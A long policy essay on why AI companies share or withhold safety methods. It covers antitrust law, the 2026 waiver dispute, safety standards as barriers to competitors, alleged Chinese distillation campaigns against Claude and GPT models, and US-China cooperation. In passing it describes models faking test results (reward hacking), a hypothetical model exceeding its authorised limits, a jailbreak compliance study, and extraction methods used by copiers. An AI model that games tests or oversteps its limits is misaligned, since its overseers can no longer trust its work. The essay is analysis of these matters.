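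Antitrust law usually permits rivals to share technical information about safety. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said companies could generally share information about cyberattacks without violating it. They meant information such as the signature of a malicious program or a way to block it, not prices, costs, customers, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds this a useful guide for sharing an AI model's vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. It is less useful for discussions of future models' capabilities or release dates.

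Sometimes the two kinds of information are hard to separate. Suppose OpenAI had told Anthropic in September 2026 that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't stay within its authorised limits and that OpenAI might have to cancel the October release. The warning could have helped Anthropic look for the same fault in Claude. As OpenAI's closest competitor, Anthropic could also have used the news of a possible cancellation to plan its own prices and releases. OpenAI could have described the fault without mentioning the release, but Anthropic might have guessed that the release was at risk.

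The table applies these distinctions to several things a company might do. The entries are rough judgements, because a court would look at the details of each agreement.

| What the company does | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Publishes a safety method for anyone to use | Very low, because it has agreed nothing with a competitor |
| Warns competitors about an attack on its safeguards | Low |
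| Explains a training method to one competitor in confidence | Low to moderate, depending on who is left out and what else they discuss |
| Tells a competitor that a fault has delayed its next model | Moderate to high, because this reveals its plans |
| Agrees with competitors that none will release a model until all have fixed the fault | High |

Antitrust law therefore gives a company almost no reason to withhold a paper. If its lawyers oppose a private exchange because they fear an investigation, the company can publish the method instead. A company that refuses to do either must have some other reason, commercial or not.

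An agreement to slow development is riskier because it can look like an agreement to restrict output, which courts treat much like price-fixing. Felstead describes a scheme in which companies would tell one another when a model failed a safety test and would all stop work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. He thinks this could be the most useful form of cooperation available, but the companies' agreement would leave customers with fewer models to choose from in the meantime.

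OpenAI's 2018 Charter could raise the same problem. It promises that if a careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI could stop competing without an agreement, but the other company would probably have to consent to its help. Felstead thinks carrying out the promise could violate the Sherman Act, though the promise is worded so vaguely that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

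A good motive might not make such an agreement lawful. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that courts applying the rule of reason must judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and that the engineers could not defend theirs by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument, although they could reply that customers gain from models that work safely.

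The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it limits the damages companies pay if they lose. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement cost them $100 million can normally recover $300 million, but only $100 million if the Act protects the project. A joint effort to test models or develop a safety method could probably qualify. The Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't cover a slowdown. Felstead proposes that Congress extend it to short pauses that respond to a specific danger.

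### The dispute over a waiver

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing AI companies could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of his proposal within hours. But OpenAI's Chris Lehane considered a waiver unnecessary. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

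Lehane and Amodei could both be right, since Lehane was describing work on safety and Amodei also wanted to discuss speed. Public debate can easily blur this difference. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow and concerned with safety standards, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to let them slow down together.

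Current and former antitrust officials criticized the idea. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, meaning that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said AI companies should not be exempt from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that real cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law already permits it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), critics of the large AI companies call the request a ruse.

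Stanley Woodward, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division in September 2026, offered to meet any AI company that had a concern. None had asked him for a meeting. Companies can also request a business review, in which they describe a plan and learn whether the department intends to challenge it. If antitrust law had been stopping them from sharing safety methods, this would have been an obvious and fairly easy step. They may have preferred not to draw attention to their plans, but Woodward's remark makes it harder to believe that the law was the main obstacle.

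Some senators had tried to create an antitrust exemption before Amodei published his essay. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year. The effort is associated with Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff. It had evidently not become law by mid-November, since Gold described it as a past attempt in September and antitrust experts were still debating in mid-November whether AI companies should get any exemption.

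The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had asked those experts about agreements to slow the release of new AI abilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of them opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One said that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt their competitors. Another feared that if regulators accepted safety as an excuse for less competition, companies would ask them to accept many other social goals as well.

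Companies have had less guidance than usual since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had described some kinds that the agencies were unlikely to challenge. Ferguson, then an ordinary FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. By July 2026 the agencies were working on a new version, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September Woodward said that the government might also update the 2014 advice on cyberattacks to cover AI.

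New guidance would offer limited help because it can't prevent customers, competitors or state governments from suing. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination between leading AI developers to slow progress. The best argument for an exemption passed by Congress is that it would give companies firmer protection. Congress passed one for cyber threats in 2015, declaring that sharing information about them for security purposes would not break the antitrust laws. Felstead suggests a similar law for AI. If it covered technical warnings and safety methods but left out prices, plans and release dates, it would address the companies' legal worry without allowing the slowdown that most alarms officials.

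### Whether shared standards protect the leaders

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, did not take part in the three companies' talks. The Straits Times reports that Cohere's chief executive accused the three of forming a cartel. On this view, companies that write an industry's safety standards can favor themselves and leave smaller competitors with costs they can't afford.

A standard can have this effect even if its terms look fair. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. A leading company with yearly revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it and might sincerely consider the cost trivial, but a company with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%.

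In one precedent, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned in 1980 that a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes in its model code, which many governments adopted as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies broke none of the association's rules, but they got around the ones meant to keep its standards fair. The Supreme Court later held that the steel company in the case could be liable under antitrust law.

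李 reports that the planned AI body would probably not assess models from Meta and many developers of open models at first, though it could include them once their models became capable enough. Being left out would spare these developers the expense, but it could hurt them if banks or governments began to buy only from certified developers, and if the companies already certified decided what counted as capable enough.

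Secret safety methods make the objection stronger. A company that has found a cheap way to stop its model from faking test results has reason to support a strict limit on faked results, because its competitors will have to spend heavily or fail to meet it, and its secret becomes more valuable as they struggle. If the three leading companies shared their methods only with each other, they would likewise gain an advantage over everyone else, much as in Snidal's argument about states.

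Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many AI executives' fears are "very genuinely held". But he notes, in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. In September, a Mozilla report put the best open models only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. A company in that position would benefit from strict rules whether or not it believed in them, so its support for them is weak evidence of its motives.

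Cohere doesn't object to common standards in principle, but it seems to care mostly about who is involved. In November 2026 it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and six other AI companies in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They promised to develop common technical standards, follow them and allow some independent testing, but nobody has yet said how the signatories will enforce these promises. Six governments also signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

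Smaller developers could also gain from shared standards. A developer with five safety researchers can't design its own tests for every danger, and would save money if leading developers published theirs. It would gain much more if they also explained how to pass them. Engineering standards bodies have faced a similar problem with patents, and many ask members to license, on reasonable terms, any patent needed to meet a standard. An AI standards body could require each member that votes for a strict limit to share at least one method that meets it. The leading developers would then have to give up some of their advantage to get the standard, and if a member refused, the others would have reason to suspect its motives for wanting the limit.

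## How company secrecy and rivalry between states affect each other

A company deciding whether to share a safety method thinks mostly about its competitors. Its government may care more about whether developers in a rival state get the method. For American officials that rival is China, and what they want doesn't always match what the company wants.

| | Government wants rival states to have the method | Government wants to keep it from them |
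|---|---|---|
| Company prefers to share | Anthropic's published design for classifiers that stop people getting help with weapons. The company decides. | Hypothetical: a company wants to publish a fix for faked tests that would also improve Chinese coding models. The company decides, unless a law lets the government stop it. |
| Company prefers to withhold | Hypothetical: a company has a secret way to keep AI agents within their authorised limits, and officials want Chinese developers to use it too. The company decides, unless the government buys the method or compels its release. | The hidden reasoning of the leading American models. The company decides, and the government helps it to prevent copying. |

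It is reasonable to assume that the American government wants China to have Anthropic's classifiers, since a weapon built with a Chinese model's help could kill Americans.

When a company and its government disagree, the law determines which side prevails. An American company needs no licence to publish a training method, and export rules generally exempt publicly available information. Officials who objected would have to persuade the company, classify the work or get a new law passed. They had more power over laser enrichment, a way of making nuclear fuel, because GE Hitachi needed a licence to build its plant. Even so, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* asks whether Silex Systems, the company behind the process, would have taken it to another country if the United States had refused the licence.

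### A government can offer only what its companies will release

American and Chinese officials planned to discuss AI safety around the Shenzhen summit of November 2026. According to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. They also planned to discuss how to report AI incidents to each other, because the emergency channel they had proposed in September was not yet working.

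Governments can trade testing practices because they run tests themselves. They have much less to offer on training because companies hold the methods. If the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation learned a company's method while testing its model and passed it to the Chinese government, every American AI company would have a reason to stop cooperating with the Center.

Suppose American negotiators want China to make its developers limit what AI agents can do without permission, and one American company has a cheap way to do this. If the company refuses to release it, the negotiators must offer something else, perhaps access to more advanced chips, which they may be far less willing to give. The government could instead pay the company for the method. In the earlier illustration, the company would lose $200 million by sharing, a small sum for a government that expects a real reduction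 in the risk of catastrophe. But officials can't buy a method they don't know exists, and a company with a valuable secret has little reason to tell them about it.

### Sharing at home, secrecy abroad

A government may want its own companies to learn from one another without foreign companies learning anything from them. In Grieco's formula, k measures how much a state cares about gaps between its own gains and another's. The US government's k would be high for a gap with China and close to zero for one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

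In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI urged model developers and cloud providers to share what they know about Chinese copying. Asianet Newsable reports that the antitrust exemption Senators Banks and Schiff proposed would have covered the same subject.

Rivalry between states makes it harder for companies to share a training method. Publishing the method also gives it to Chinese developers, and sharing it privately gives spies more places to look. If each company with the method had an independent 5% chance a year of losing it to a foreign rival, the yearly chance of a leak would be 5% with one company and about 26% with six.

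AI companies have more commercial reason to withhold safety methods from domestic rivals than from foreign ones. OpenAI would probably lose more customers by helping Anthropic than by helping a Chinese developer that can't sell to the American government or to many Western banks. A company would therefore welcome official help against foreign copying but resist official pressure to share with domestic competitors.

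### The distillation dispute of 2026

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about developers who distill a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. OpenAI had warned American lawmakers about DeepSeek a few weeks earlier, according to Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Claude Under Large Scale Distillation Attacks By Chinese AI Labs*.

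Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) summarises a second report with higher numbers, in which Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Alibaba's operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the records to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts, or on average one per account every 100 seconds.

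Moonshot was allegedly harder to spot because it sent about 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 accounts. Each account sent fewer than six requests a day, which looks like ordinary use. Anthropic said the requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were talking to its Kimi model but were receiving Claude's answers.

OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI had found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

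Anthropic based its February accusations on internet addresses, shared payment methods and information attached to the requests. Some of this evidence matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, but it did not publish the logs, so outsiders have to rely on the word of a company with an interest in the outcome.

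The security agencies support the accusations. They named six Chinese developers, including StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. But their advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither was on sale before August 2025. It also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI let anyone download and modify that model for free.

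Some of the other evidence is public. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and using them to train a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material. These papers show that Chinese researchers openly distil American models, but on a far smaller scale than Anthropic alleges, and they don't show that anyone used fake accounts.

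None of this shows how much the Chinese developers gained from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap. Two people who know the developers' work said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. The number of exchanges shows how much a developer asked, but not how much its model improved. Only the developers could measure that improvement, by comparing models trained with and without the copied answers.

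Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. DeepSeek's researchers, answering reviewers of their 2025 paper in *Nature*, denied training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning, though they accepted that text from the web would have included some AI output. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters or the Chinese newspaper Global Times. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian once ran a research institute at the developer SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused as well.

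ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, apparently anticipated the problem. In 2023 it barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026) in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual-property theft. Bessent was more cautious, writing in July that sanctions would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale campaigns "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation is not theft. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft but promised nothing specific.

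No court has accepted that this is theft, and the companies mainly allege breaches of their terms of service. Trade-secret law lets a competitor work out a method from a product it obtained lawfully, so a claim of theft would probably depend more on the fake accounts than on the training.

### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

Anthropic gives a safety reason for stopping distillation. It says copied models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards against bioweapons and cyberattacks, so dangerous abilities spread without protection. It did not report testing this claim.

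A competitor that trains on Claude's answers doesn't get safeguards that are separate from the model, such as Anthropic's misuse classifiers.

A copied model is less certain to inherit Claude's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. A copier who asks millions of questions about programming will collect very few refusals for its model to learn from. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found in 2023 that further training on harmless examples can weaken a model's existing refusals. But a copier can add its own safety training, as it would have to if it had built the model from scratch.

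In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center is part of the US government, which is not neutral about DeepSeek, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. The result shows that DeepSeek's model had weak safeguards, but not that distillation weakened them, because a developer that spent little on safeguards would get the same result without copying another model. A proper test would train one copy of a base model on Claude's answers and another copy on other good answers, then compare how often the two refuse malicious requests.

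Distillation may also spread some of the benefits of a safety method. If Claude solves programming problems honestly, a model trained on its answers may fake fewer tests. A company that copies Claude this way could therefore get much of the everyday dependability that customers pay for, but little of the protection against weapons misuse, which customers don't pay for.

### A public reason for a commercial secret

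National security gives a company a respectable reason to keep secrets it would want to keep anyway. Anthropic warned in February that foreign developers could pass copied abilities to armies and intelligence services. The NSA and other agencies made the same argument in an advisory, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* (2026). Yet Anthropic also said that each copying campaign targeted Claude's "most differentiated capabilities", and these capabilities (reasoning as an agent, using tools and writing code) are the ones that sell Claude.

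Officials also mix national and commercial reasons. When a country's companies are ahead, its national lead is nearly the same as their market lead. The agencies warned of a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged companies to stop campaigns that could "close the gap in advancements made by American companies", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

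Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones, with some exceptions. This restriction makes more sense as protection for sales than as a safety measure, because it applies to a French company with excellent safeguards as much as to a Chinese one with none. If missing safeguards were the whole concern, the companies could license their outputs to developers who agreed to add safeguards.

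The proposed remedies also do more than one job. The entries below are judgements.

| Remedy | Effect on safety | Effect on market position |
|---|---|---|
| Banning fraudulent accounts | Slows the spread of dangerous abilities | Slows cheaper competitors |
| Secretly giving suspected copiers worse answers | Slows copying, but can mislead honest testers | Slows competitors, but may drive away customers flagged by mistake |
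| Sanctions on Chinese developers | Uncertain, and could make cooperation on safety harder | Shuts competitors out of some markets |
| The same safety standards for Chinese and American models | Could require the missing safeguards directly | Depends on who writes the standards |

Infobae relays one case in which security clearly helped. Z.ai first tried to extract the cyber abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but turned to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were harder to break. Keeping hacking abilities from a developer that might release them to everyone has some value, even if it also protects Anthropic's sales.

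A defence that protects one company may only push copiers towards another company's models. Anthropic said its new safeguards had cut the amount of data that copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. In October, anonymous sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was easier to copy. IBTimes UK notes that no public technical evidence confirms this. If the claim is true, Anthropic's position improved while the public's risk stayed much the same. Sharing the new defences with OpenAI would help the public more than keeping them private. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of copying with other developers.

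Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Their argument is serious, because a developer can't withdraw a model or repair its safeguards after releasing the weights. They also have a lot to gain, since open-weight models undercut their prices. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep competitors out. Bessent wants Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones. That would be the most direct way to deal with missing safeguards, but the United States had no detailed standards for its own models when Axios reported his remark.

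### Who else the defences shut out

A company can't easily make its models harder for Chinese developers to study without also making them harder for everyone else to study. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups because copiers had used these routes most often, but honest academics and small competitors use them too. Similarly, a company that hides its model's reasoning from Chinese engineers to prevent distillation also hides it from American safety researchers.

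The advisory lists signs of copying, such as round-the-clock use and new accounts that quickly reach their limits. A researcher who automatically tests a model on tens of thousands of similar prompts would show the same signs. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier, and a detector catches 95% of copiers but flags 0.5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts, the detector would flag 95 copiers and about 500 honest customers.

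The agencies also suggest secretly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model or limiting how deeply the model reasons. A company that bans an honest researcher by mistake will probably hear about it, but an outside tester downgraded in this way would unknowingly publish results for a model that ordinary customers never use. A company that adopts these defences therefore needs a dependable way to exempt testers, though independent testers may not want to ask the company's permission.

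Restrictions on Chinese models would also hinder research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to them would be a "big problem for doing research", because scientists can freely study and modify open-weight models. Anthropic staff helped develop inoculation prompting on a Qwen model from Alibaba, a company that Anthropic now accuses of copying Claude.

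### Chinese developers and open weights

Chinese developers publish safety work as well as models. In September 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight models that screen users' questions and chatbots' answers. The models cover 119 languages and sort text into safe, controversial and unsafe, so each customer can decide how to treat controversial text. One version checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. A technical report describes how Alibaba's researchers trained the models. The same month, another Alibaba team released Oyster-I, a model trained to steer people in distress towards help instead of simply refusing to talk to them.

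DeepSeek's *Nature* paper, also from September 2025, included a safety assessment of R1. The researchers rated the model alone about as safe as OpenAI's GPT-4o and described the extra filter that DeepSeek uses in its own service. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which doesn't depend on sales, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Seventeen Chinese companies had earlier signed safety commitments that a think tank under China's industry ministry drew up.

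This work is substantial, though little of it addresses the dangers that worry American safety researchers most. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades in its summer 2025 safety index. The index rewards voluntary public promises, which are less common in China, where companies answer more directly to regulators.

Openness helps these developers compete. A European business that would never send its data to a Chinese company can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can give a model away and still earn money when customers run it on Alibaba's cloud. A free filter like Qwen3Guard makes Qwen easier to use in a product, and Alibaba gives up little by publishing it, since few customers would choose a supplier for its filter. Anthropic was likewise more open about its misuse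 classifiers than about its fix for faked tests.

Releasing a model's weights also doesn't reveal its training data or the steps that produced it, though competitors can run and modify the model. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, which suggests that it opens models when that suits its business. A Chinese developer that took the lead might become as secretive as its American competitors.

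Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its filter and train away its refusals. The most valuable safety method for developers of open-weight models would be one that survives these changes. They would have little commercial reason to keep it secret, because it would protect outsiders and might annoy customers who want to modify the model.

### What rival states could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what safety research countries such as the United States and China could do together without weakening themselves. It considers four risks of joint work: making the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, helping the rival catch up, exposing secrets about other technology, and giving the rival a chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

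They judged four areas of research against these risks. The last column is an addition.

| Area | Example | Their judgement | Does a company need to consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Better suited | Not to design the method, but to use it in the company's data centre, unless a law compels access |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | Better suited | No, unless the protocol includes the company's own procedures |
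| Infrastructure | Shared software or computers for safety research | Harder | Not for public tools, but yes for the company's own |
| Evaluations | Testing what a model can do at its best | Harder | Often, because testers need the model and ways to draw out its abilities |

Protocols are safe to discuss because they mostly record what both sides already know, but this also means that neither side learns a new method. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) likewise describes risk-management protocols and incident reporting as safer to discuss than technical matters.

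Bucknall and colleagues weigh the dangers to states much more than the losses to companies. They mention commercial secrets only in passing, when they say a state could share a technique that reduces global risk if doing so doesn't reveal sensitive commercial or security information. For many methods, that condition determines whether a state could share them. A government would hesitate to share a fix for reward hacking because it would help a rival's models catch up, and sharing it would also cost the company sales. A classifier against weapons misuse would help the rival less and cost the company less. Governments and companies may therefore disagree about sharing less often than the table of their preferences suggests.

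Universities in different countries can do some safety research together without any company's permission. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. Academics can jointly develop a new test or a way to verify computing power, but they cannot use the methods that companies keep secret.

The best-known precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this and other cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Bucknall and colleagues take two explanations for the sharing from his work: both governments could see the benefit of avoiding an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough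 to explain without giving away how the weapons worked.

Ding argues that more complex devices are harder to pass on because experts have to teach one another practical knowledge that a description leaves out, and they need to trust each other first. RAND similarly concludes that contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. Such contact has become rarer in the nuclear field. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but rivalry has since derailed official work there, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear risks. NTI helped bring unofficial experts from both countries to the centre in July 2026.

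The American government controlled the design of the locks, so no company had to agree to their transfer, but it doesn't control the methods of OpenAI or Anthropic. Even if it obtained a written description of a method, Ding's point about practical knowledge would still apply. Inoculation prompting, for example, can lose much of its effect after a small change in wording. Chinese engineers might need help from the company employees who made the method work.

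Civilian reactors are a closer parallel to AI because a company owned the technology. Westinghouse agreed to sell its AP1000 reactor to China and transfer the technology, and China now builds its own version, the CAP1000, which appears in Pan's account of nuclear diplomacy between the United States and China. Westinghouse was paid for agreeing to the transfer, and an AI company could also ask for payment to share its safety methods. The price would have to cover the revenue it expected to lose from customers who left once Chinese developers no longer needed its help.
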